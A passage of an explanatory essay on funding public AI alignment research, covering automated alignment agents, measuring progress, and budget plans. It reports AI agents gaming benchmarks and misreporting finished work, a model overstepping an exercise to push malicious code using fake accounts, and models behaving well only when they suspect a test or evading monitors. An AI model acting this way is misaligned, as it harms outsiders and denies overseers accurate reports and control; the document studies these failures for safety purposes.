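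The comparison gave the agents an advantage, though. The humans only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Some agents worked out an example's correct label by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the ways the agents cheated.

The methods also transferred unevenly. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and coding problems; one worked on both and the other failed on code. One method had scored 0.78 earlier, but when they applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted it badly.

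Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten faults that researchers can already measure, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents at a time, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix one fault in a small model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A method's score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, averaged over several tests so that it got no credit if even one test did not improve.

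Charts in the paper's earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, show that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for exploiting loopholes in a task. The later version's title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized". The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one test, their methods did not carry over to others.

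For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On disguised harmful requests, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the best agent method closed 67%. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the chip it used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison.

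They also had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full alignment training. This is the most relevant result for a large program because a weaker model improved a stronger, commercial-quality one. However, Sonnet had worked to improve its results on the same automated audit that produced the final score, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training.

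*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a much less favorable result. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol did better of the two, achieving 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for slower training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until luck produced a better score, and neither was open about it. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper still did not match the human method.

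The results differ partly because Epoch AI compared its agents with a single human success, while the Anthropic experiments compared theirs with ordinary attempts. Agents that try hundreds of variations can beat an ordinary attempt. They have not yet shown they can produce the rare idea that changes how everybody works, and alignment may depend on a few such ideas.

### Many copies of one researcher

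Agents running on the same model tend to produce the same ideas. In the April experiment, agents that chose their own directions soon settled on a few, and the team made faster progress when each agent started with a different one. In August, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique, as did 95% of those for reducing power-seeking. Starting the agents with different human ideas did not help this time, perhaps because a better model needed less guidance or because all the agents had first read a survey of earlier work.

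Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how 936 agents run by 35 laboratories published studies and reviewed each other's work for twelve weeks. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) likewise found that people were still pivotal in devising new benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

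This matters because a steady price helps less if k is low. Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 0.39 for chess programs measured the returns to running more computer tests, so it may be a better guide to AI labor than estimates based on human researchers. With k = 0.39 and a steady price, a tenfold budget buys 2.5 times the progress, hardly more than the 2.2 times it would buy with human labor at k = 0.7 and e = 1. A program could probably raise k by using models from different companies and paying people to find new directions, but finding new directions would again require the scarce researchers.

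### When a computer can check the answer

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

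People had to confirm only that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking software worked. They didn't have to read 17 million lines or trust Claude. A checker like this makes even very unreliable labor useful. If agents make 10,000 attempts at a problem and ten are right, a perfect checker finds the ten, and the other attempts use up only computing time. A human reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts would pass about 100 of them, leaving a funder with ten wrong answers for every right one.

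In alignment research, a computer can check a proof about a precisely described system, but nobody can yet write "does what its developers intend" as a statement in Lean. Benchmarks are a partial substitute because a computer can score them quickly. However, they can reward the wrong behavior, as the agents' cheating showed.

Resolution, the nonprofit that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, thinks theory can supply some of the missing checks. An agent that only tries to raise a benchmark score has one source of feedback, while a theory has to be consistent, its proofs have to hold, and its predictions have to match experiments. Resolution says "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and describes theory and experiment as two different filters for false progress.

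To see why a second filter helps, suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are right. An experiment that passes 90% of the right results and 20% of the wrong ones leaves 90 right and 180 wrong. If a theoretical check is then applied to those, with the same error rates and mistakes independent of the experiment's, it leaves 81 right and 36 wrong. The share of right results rises from 10% to 33% after the experiment and to 69% after both checks.

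One of Resolution's examples is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can decide which is right. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy in a debate, and learning theory might show whether training would lead a model to that strategy. Resolution hopes to prove that, given enough training and data, such methods make unsafe behavior tolerably rare.

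Those proofs will depend on simplifying assumptions, because no one has such a guarantee for the neural networks that companies train. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but only experiments and judgment can show whether the assumptions are close enough to the truth. Resolution acknowledges this and says that automation may not work in time. It also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Riemann had stated his hypothesis long before Claude tried to prove it, but alignment researchers often don't know what they should be trying to prove.

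The argument for theory is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the Riemann proof might suggest. A program could use cheap AI labor very efficiently on well-posed mathematical questions, but it would need people to pose them.

### Where the bottleneck moves

The work that AI agents don't speed up limits how much they can speed up research, just as steps that have to wait for earlier ones limit how much extra staff can speed up a project. If coding and experiments take up half of a researcher's time and AI makes them ten times as fast, research overall is only 1.8 times as fast. If they take up 90% of the time, research is 5.3 times as fast.

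In software, AI has already raised activity far more than output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures describe the same programmers, 2.8 times the activity led to 1.3 times the releases, an elasticity of about one quarter.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI has helped less with laboratory work. Alignment research has an advantage because most of its experiments run on computers. Its backlog is more likely to consist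 of results that nobody has had time to judge than of untested hypotheses.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks and computing power to become the main bottlenecks.

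Even so, AI could greatly increase how much money each researcher can use. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. If the 1,400 people in Abramovitch's rough count of the AI safety field used as much, they would spend $210 million a year on AI labor at the lower rate or $2.45 billion at the higher one. But OpenAI doesn't show that researchers who spend ten times as much discover ten times as much.

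The evidence on whole companies is mixed. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR, an outside group that evaluates AI, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

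Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a company leader, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already control part of the computing used to develop new Gemini models.

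Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress at its old rate. The situation may also have changed between the two. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it relied on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was giving an opinion about products his company sells.

If AI speeds up alignment research, it will speed up capabilities research too. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, points out that running alignment experiments takes much the same skills as running capabilities experiments. Conceptual work, such as deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, is harder to automate because it has no clear signal of progress. Alignment research could therefore produce far more than it does now and still fall further behind capabilities research.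 Cotton-Barratt advises preparing by working out which quantities AI agents should measure and improve.

### Researchers with the flaws they study

An AI that does alignment research may have the same faults it is supposed to remove. For example, a model that has learned to please its scorers might produce alignment research that only looks right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could lead a company to release a dangerous model even if no agent was deliberately sabotaging the research. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, now leads Resolution.

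Their main worry is the final judgment about whether a new model is safe, which has to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of ten studies has a 10% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that the agents share a blind spot that hides the fault from all of them, the chance that all ten studies miss it is at least 5%, and another hundred studies by the same agents won't bring it below that.

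Some of these faults are already visible. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished 29% of the time. In the August experiment, a monitor caught cheating in only 2.4% of attempts, and none of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it might have missed cheating that the model tends to overlook. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents are not good enough at locating cheating in research.

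One reply is to give agents only the work that people can score and leave the rest to humans. Wen and colleagues say this would free researchers for vaguer and riskier questions. They also say they spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. Resolution plans to have models from different companies check each other, which should help as long as the models don't all learn the same mistakes from similar data.

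A more ambitious reply is to make agents trustworthy on work that people can't easily score. Researchers might train them on easier tasks and hope that good behavior carries over, or break a hard judgment into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues consider these the leading methods but say that both have unsolved problems. Developing either one is alignment research, so a program would need to make progress on alignment before it could safely hand much of the work to AI.

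Human scientists also share blind spots, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Physicists believed for decades in an invisible substance that carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But as with the steam boilers, that kind of correction works only when mistakes are survivable. The replies are therefore much weaker when the decision is whether a highly capable system is safe to release.

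### Saving money to buy compute later

Some people in the field think donors should save tens of billions of dollars to buy computing power for AI systems that do research shortly before superintelligence arrives. Later models will be better researchers, and the price of a given amount of AI work will probably fall. Ord's argument about nearsightedness also favors waiting, because work that takes people months now may take an AI agent an afternoon in two years.

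Suppose the price of AI research labor halves every year, so that money saved for two years buys four times as much. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that work done then will come too late. The table shows the expected progress from a fixed budget, with spending it all now counted as 1:

| | All now | All in two years | Half now, half in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.42 |
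| k = 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Saving all the money for later is best only if there is little or no duplication. Otherwise, splitting it between now and later is better, because fewer agents work at the same time. The calculation leaves out any help that early results give to later work, which would make spending some money now more valuable.

The best AI labor may also not be for sale when buyers want it. Resolution warns that companies may withhold their strongest models for long periods, or share them only with organizations that have very good security. Companies can also find other uses for their chips. When OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models in August 2026, it moved chips to other models and made up about 85% of the reduction within a week. If AI is rapidly improving AI by the time a government wants to buy this labor, the government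 might have to outbid companies that expect enormous profits from every chip.

Governments also have less reason than donors to save. A donor who spends a fortune today can't spend it again in 2029, but a government can borrow or raise taxes when it needs more money. Governments have more trouble acting quickly, so a sensible compromise would be to negotiate now for the right to buy chip time and use the best models later, and to have legislators approve the money in advance on stated conditions. Meanwhile, the program could pay people to build secure facilities, design better tests and learn to manage large groups of agents, since it couldn't do these things quickly in an emergency.

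## Whether progress in alignment can be measured

Alignment research has no agreed unit of output, and the choice of unit can determine whether progress looks proportional to spending. Suppose one program spends $1 billion and its models fail a certain test 10% of the time, while another spends $10 billion and its models fail 1% of the time. The larger program did 1.1 times as well if we measure how often models pass (an elasticity of 0.04), but ten times as well if we measure how rare failures are (an elasticity of one).

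For a model that handles millions of tasks, counting failures is closer to what people care about. But a count gives every failure the same weight, and the remaining 1% could include the only ones that would cause a catastrophe.

A measure also has to keep working after money depends on it, because researchers and companies will then look for ways to raise it without making any model safer.

### Papers, adoption, opinions and proofs

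Papers and citations are the easiest measures of progress to count and among the easiest to inflate. Researchers can split one result into three papers or cite their friends. AI agents that write up experiments for a few dollars an hour make inflation easier, since a laboratory paid per paper could use the agents to produce almost any number of them.

Adoption by frontier labs is harder to fake, because a company spends time and computing power on every method it uses. A method still in use after a year probably does something. But companies prefer methods that improve their products, so adoption would undercount the work they neglect, and that work is the main reason for a public program. A company that wanted to please a government could also announce a method and then apply it too lightly to matter. Outsiders couldn't tell without seeing how the company trained its models.

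Expert judges can recognize progress that can't be counted, such as a failed experiment that saves other researchers years. However, most people able to judge alignment research would be working for a large program or hoping for its grants, and its managers could choose judges who share their theory of the problem. Judges could compare pairs of results without being told who paid for them, though in such a small field they would often guess correctly.

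A proof is the hardest of these measures to fake, since a computer can check it. But a program that paid researchers for each theorem would get easy theorems, or theorems whose assumptions leave out the hard part of the problem. For example, a proof that a model behaves well if its training covered every situation it meets is of little use, because no training covers every situation.

### Benchmarks that tracked capability

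In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the safety benchmarks then in use measured anything distinct from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then found the single weighted combination of those scores that best captured the differences among the models, and used it as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.

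Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so these two "alignment" benchmarks behaved much like two more capability tests. A company could train a larger model, get a higher score and advertise it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

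The result is more damaging to the benchmarks than to alignment research. Both tests measure whether people like a model's answers, and people like competent answers. The correlation also doesn't prove that capability caused the higher scores, since companies that can afford large models may also spend more on alignment. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test scored by coin flips would have a correlation with capability of about zero.

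They recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A funder could go further and train two copies of the same model, one with a new alignment method and one without. Both copies start with the same abilities, so a difference in their scores is much better evidence about the method, provided the funder also checks that the method hasn't changed those abilities.

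Newer tests focus more on what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls measuring this a much harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do. OpenAI has built realistic conversations in health, law, education and other fields to test whether a model stays honest and open to correction under pressure. It also trains models on these conversations, so a high score on them would be weak evidence on its own.

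Some newer tests have the opposite problem from MT-Bench, because every model gets the same score. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of research sabotage in the four models tested. That is good news, but a test that no model fails can't show improvement or prove that the true failure rate is zero. A model that passes 300 out of 300 independent tests could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence.

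### A failed test, replayed

In July 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise and gave it access to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published that October, says the attack caused no real-world harm.

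Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it sent the code, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 about this scenario, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task, it attacked every time. It still attacked in three of 25 runs after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would do harm. A benchmark that only tests whether models can identify wrong actions could therefore give a high score to a model that takes those actions anyway.

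The same team then tested eight models in 100 similar invented scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

| | Attempted attacks | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
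| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

This test clearly measures something other than capability. Attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but they nearly vanished in the models Anthropic released after Mythos 5. On its face, that is a huge improvement in alignment within a few months.

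But the later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, though Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will score better as it gets better at spotting tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the cause.

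Some arithmetic shows how much is at stake. If a model never attacks when it recognizes a test, then

measured attack rate = (share of tests it fails to recognize) × (attack rate when it suspects nothing)

For a model as aggressive as Mythos 5 to score 1%, it would have to recognize about 98% of the scenarios as tests. That is high but not absurd, since UK AISI found in separate work that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted. If a model that scored 1% recognized 90% of the scenarios, its true rate would be 10%. The real improvement over Mythos 5 would be sixfold, but a funder who believed the score would think it was sixtyfold.

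The error can also go the other way. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought there was nobody to hurt. The zero for GPT-5.5 might mostly reflect a lack of skill, given its reasons for stopping.

### Counting incidents

Real incidents avoid part of this problem because they happen when a model is doing what it takes to be ordinary work, but somebody has to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The search found three cases of Claude models breaking into outside systems but missed a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious.

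Known incidents rose from three in 141,000 transcripts to four in 481 million, but the rate fell from one in 47,000 to one in 120 million, a factor of more than 2,500. It fell because most of the added transcripts came from work where such an incident was unlikely. A company whose funding depended on its incident rate could lower it by searching less carefully or by adding millions of harmless conversations to the total.

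A model's explanations can also hide an incident. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with poorly supported claims that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, because of similar reasoning, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged an earlier incident involving the same model.

### Measuring what a model is trying to do

A different approach is to measure something inside the model's decision-making that predicts its behavior in new situations. One candidate is reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, which is training on scores, a model may learn to work out what its grader (usually another program) will score highly instead of doing the task as intended. As with human feedback, researchers can't tell from the scores alone which it has learned.

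Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure reward-seeking by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the company's leaders value. They train one copy on invented documents which say that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leaders value honesty. The other copy's documents swap the two. Both copies then face a task they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies break it.

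They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, all before any safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The gap also widened on average across 14 coding tests, though more on some than others.

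A funder could use this method to find out whether a training technique makes a model less dependent on pleasing its grader, even when ordinary scores don't change. Companies would have to give permission to retrain their models. The method can also be gamed. GPT-5.5 sometimes recognized the conflict between users and grader as a test and sided with the users for that reason, and a company could train its models to ignore documents of this kind.

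Nobody yet knows how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so one failed replication doesn't refute the original, but it does mean that a funder shouldn't use the gap to measure progress yet.

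A theory of which kinds of training produce reward-seeking would help explain such differences. Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a framework for such a theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework breaks down a change in how common a trait is by the training pressures that caused it.

The basic idea resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate study, borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form,

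change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers contain flattery, and that flattering answers get an average reward of 0.6 while the others get 0.4. Dividing the covariance between flattery and reward (0.05) by the average reward (0.5) gives an increase of 0.1, so flattery rises from 50% of answers to 60%. It spreads because it tends to occur in answers that score well, even though no one set out to reward it. Real training is messier, but in the study's simulations, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

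The framework of van der Weij and his co-authors and the toy model in *Physics of RL* both predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. With 1,000 practice runs spread over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded in about 100 runs, while "find out what the grader wants" can be rewarded in all 1,000. If this is right, adding variety, a standard remedy for models that learn the wrong lesson, could make reward seeking worse.

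Researchers could test the prediction by training two copies of a model with the same computing power, one on ten kinds of task and one on a thousand, and measuring each with Højmark and colleagues' method. A funder could then measure whether alignment researchers can predict what a training plan will produce. That ability is more useful than a good score on a finished model, because a developer can use it before building a system that might be dangerous to test.

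### The moon, cancer and alignment

Apollo's success was easy to judge, since anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. The cancer death rate took decades to fall, but it was a real measure of progress that better detection couldn't distort much. Survival rates are easier to distort. Someone who is diagnosed with cancer at 67 and dies of it at 70 doesn't count as a five-year survivor, but would if they had been diagnosed at 64, even though they would have lived no longer.

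Most measures of alignment are more like survival rates in medicine than death rates, because they can change when detection changes, even if the underlying problem doesn't. Closer monitoring makes incidents look more common, and models that recognize tests make them look rarer. The nearest equivalent to a death rate would be the harm that misaligned systems do per task. That is worth tracking for everyday failures, but it can't warn of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a program meant to prevent one has to act before the harm appears in the data.

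### What a program could publish each year

A public program could track progress in alignment by publishing a few numbers that are hard to game all at once, since no single number would be enough. An office that neither awards nor receives the program's grants should produce them.

The most useful measure would be a yearly comparison on fixed models. Each year the office would take the same partly trained model, apply that year's best public alignment methods, and run tests the researchers had never seen. Because the starting model would stay the same, better scores couldn't come from a more capable one. If $1 billion of research cut the failure rate from 8% to 4% and the next $3 billion cut it from 4% to 2%, the price of a halving would have tripled, and the government would have a rough measure of its returns. Old models don't have all the faults of new ones, so the office should repeat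 the comparison on the newest model available. It should report every score with its correlation with capability and the share of tests the model recognized as tests.

Before a company trains its next model, funded teams should also publish forecasts of how it will behave, such as how often the model will attack outsiders in scenarios like UK AISI's. The office would choose the questions so that teams couldn't pick easy ones, and would compare the forecasts with the guess that the next model will behave like the last. That guess would have done very badly between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. If the teams' forecasts still aren't more accurate than that guess after several years, the teams probably don't understand much more than when they started, even if they have published many papers.

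The office should report how many incidents it found, what kinds of work it searched and how many transcripts of each kind it searched. It could hide 100 invented incidents among the real transcripts to find out how many the search misses. If the search found 80 of them, the true number of incidents would be about a quarter higher than the number reported.

The yearly account should also list the methods that companies were still using a year after adopting them, as confirmed by an auditor with access to the companies' model training. It should also list the published results that other teams had tried and failed to reproduce. Failed replications like the one on Olmo are cheap to run, but researchers have little reason to publish them unless somebody pays for them.

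## What budgets of one, ten and a hundred billion dollars a year could buy

A public alignment program would spend most of its money on researchers and computing power, and smaller sums on training newcomers and on shared facilities such as a secure data center and a testing office. Today's prices are enough to sketch spending plans for budgets of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion a year. The plans are only illustrations, because nobody knows how many able people would join at a given salary.

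### What researchers, chips and training cost

Frontier labs pay several times what other employers do. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per worker, and salaries there typically start above $200,000 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*). It had about 5,300 employees by the end of September and fewer before that, so the average cost was at least $1.2 million a year per person.

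Public bodies pay far less. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for AI, advertised fixed-term research posts at roughly £45,500 to £58,500.

A government may not need to match the highest salaries. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that pay runs from about $50,000 for postdocs to over $30 million for the most sought-after people at frontier labs, and argues that ability varies much less than pay. A company with a billion users gains a great deal from a slightly better model, so it will pay a huge premium for a slightly better researcher. A government wouldn't be selling a model to all those users, so it could hire people who are nearly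 as good without paying that premium.

Hiring more very good researchers is a weaker substitute for hiring stars when experiments are scarce. In Epoch AI's example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something from three of them and a very good researcher from two, and hiring more very good researchers doesn't produce the third insight. A program with only a few large training runs a year would therefore need some stars to choose them.

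Computing has become more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year rental of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the March price, a chip costs about $20,600 a year. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier, though the mix of chips on offer changed in that time. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Researchers who experiment on small models can often use old chips, so part of the field's computing is getting cheaper.

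Prices for training people are harder to find. Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits, or $150,000 per fellow, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. These aren't alignment fellowships. Adding one person to a MATS group once cost only about $20,000 to $25,000, but a large program would also have to pay for new mentors and offices.

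### Three spending plans

Suppose a program spends 40% of any budget on researchers, 50% on computing, 5% on training and 5% on shared facilities. Computing's share is smaller than at Anthropic, which spent nearly three times as much on computing as on personnel in the first half of 2026. Suppose also that a researcher costs $400,000 a year in the $1 billion program, including benefits and support staff. That is about twice the British institute's top ordinary salary and a third of Anthropic's average cost.

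In larger programs, pay rises according to the supply elasticity of researchers:

| | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, if elasticity is 1 | 1,000 at $400,000 | 3,200 at $1.3 million | 10,000 at $4 million |
| Researchers, if elasticity is 3 | 1,000 at $400,000 | 5,600 at $710,000 | 32,000 at $1.3 million |
| H100 chips, rented all year | 24,000 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
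| New fellows a year | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| Shared facilities | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Managers, at $40 million each | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |

Experienced people would run short first. With one leader for every ten researchers and one mentor for every five fellows, the $1 billion program would need about 170 experienced people. The $10 billion program would need between 980 and 1,230, which is most of the 1,400 people in Abramovitch's rough count of the whole AI safety field. It would also need 250 managers, at least four times the number of AI safety grantmakers in the world today. The $100 billion program would need at least 7,600 leaders and mentors, several times the number of people now in the field.

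Buying enough computing becomes a problem only for the largest program. The smallest program's $500 million would cover about ten days of Anthropic's spending on computing at its rate in early 2026. But the largest program's $50 billion a year would be a noticeable share of even a very large market. Quartz (2026) reports that the four largest cloud companies are projected to invest $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to future computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Government orders of $50 billion a year would push prices up further, so the table's figure of 2.4 million chips is probably too high.

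The government could build its own data centers instead of renting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so $50 billion a year would build a little over one gigawatt annually. A program without a grid connection would have to wait for one, and *The Compute Coalition*, by Phillips Robins et al., finds that the time it takes to get electricity affects a data center's returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do.

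### How much more progress

With a duplication penalty of 0.7, the budget-to-progress formula gives these multiples of what the $1 billion program achieves in a year:

| | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only, elasticity 1 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| Researchers only, elasticity 3 | 3.35 | 11.2 |
| Half on computing that replaces researchers, elasticity 1 | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Half on computing that replaces researchers, elasticity 3 | 4.2 | 18.7 |

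The last two rows assume that AI agents can do everything a researcher does and that the price of computing stays the same. With a tenfold budget and an elasticity of 1, the program gets 3.2 times the human labor and ten times the AI labor. The average of the two is 6.6, and 6.6 to the power 0.7 is 3.7.

If each researcher can use only a fixed amount of computing, extra chips sit idle and the multiples fall to those in the first two rows. Managers would then do better to move money from chips to salaries. The multiples also depend heavily on whether AI agents duplicate each other's work more than people do. With a duplication penalty of 0.39, the value Erdil and colleagues found for chess programs, the 16.5 in the table drops to 4.8.

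The government would also be adding to existing funding. The *ai safety funder bulletin* forecasts about $1.85 billion in AI safety giving for 2026. Under the researchers-only formula, adding $1 billion to that total would make the field 16 to 25% faster, adding $10 billion would make it 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast, and adding $100 billion would make it 4.1 to 8.2 times as fast. The gains would be smaller still if the total included frontier labs' own spending on alignment.

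### Projects that could use very large sums

Several people have listed alignment projects big enough for a government. One list that circulated online has three items for alignment research with a yearly price or a total:

- **High salaries for people at AI companies:** $7 billion a year, for 50 stars at $100 million each and 200 junior people at $10 million each.
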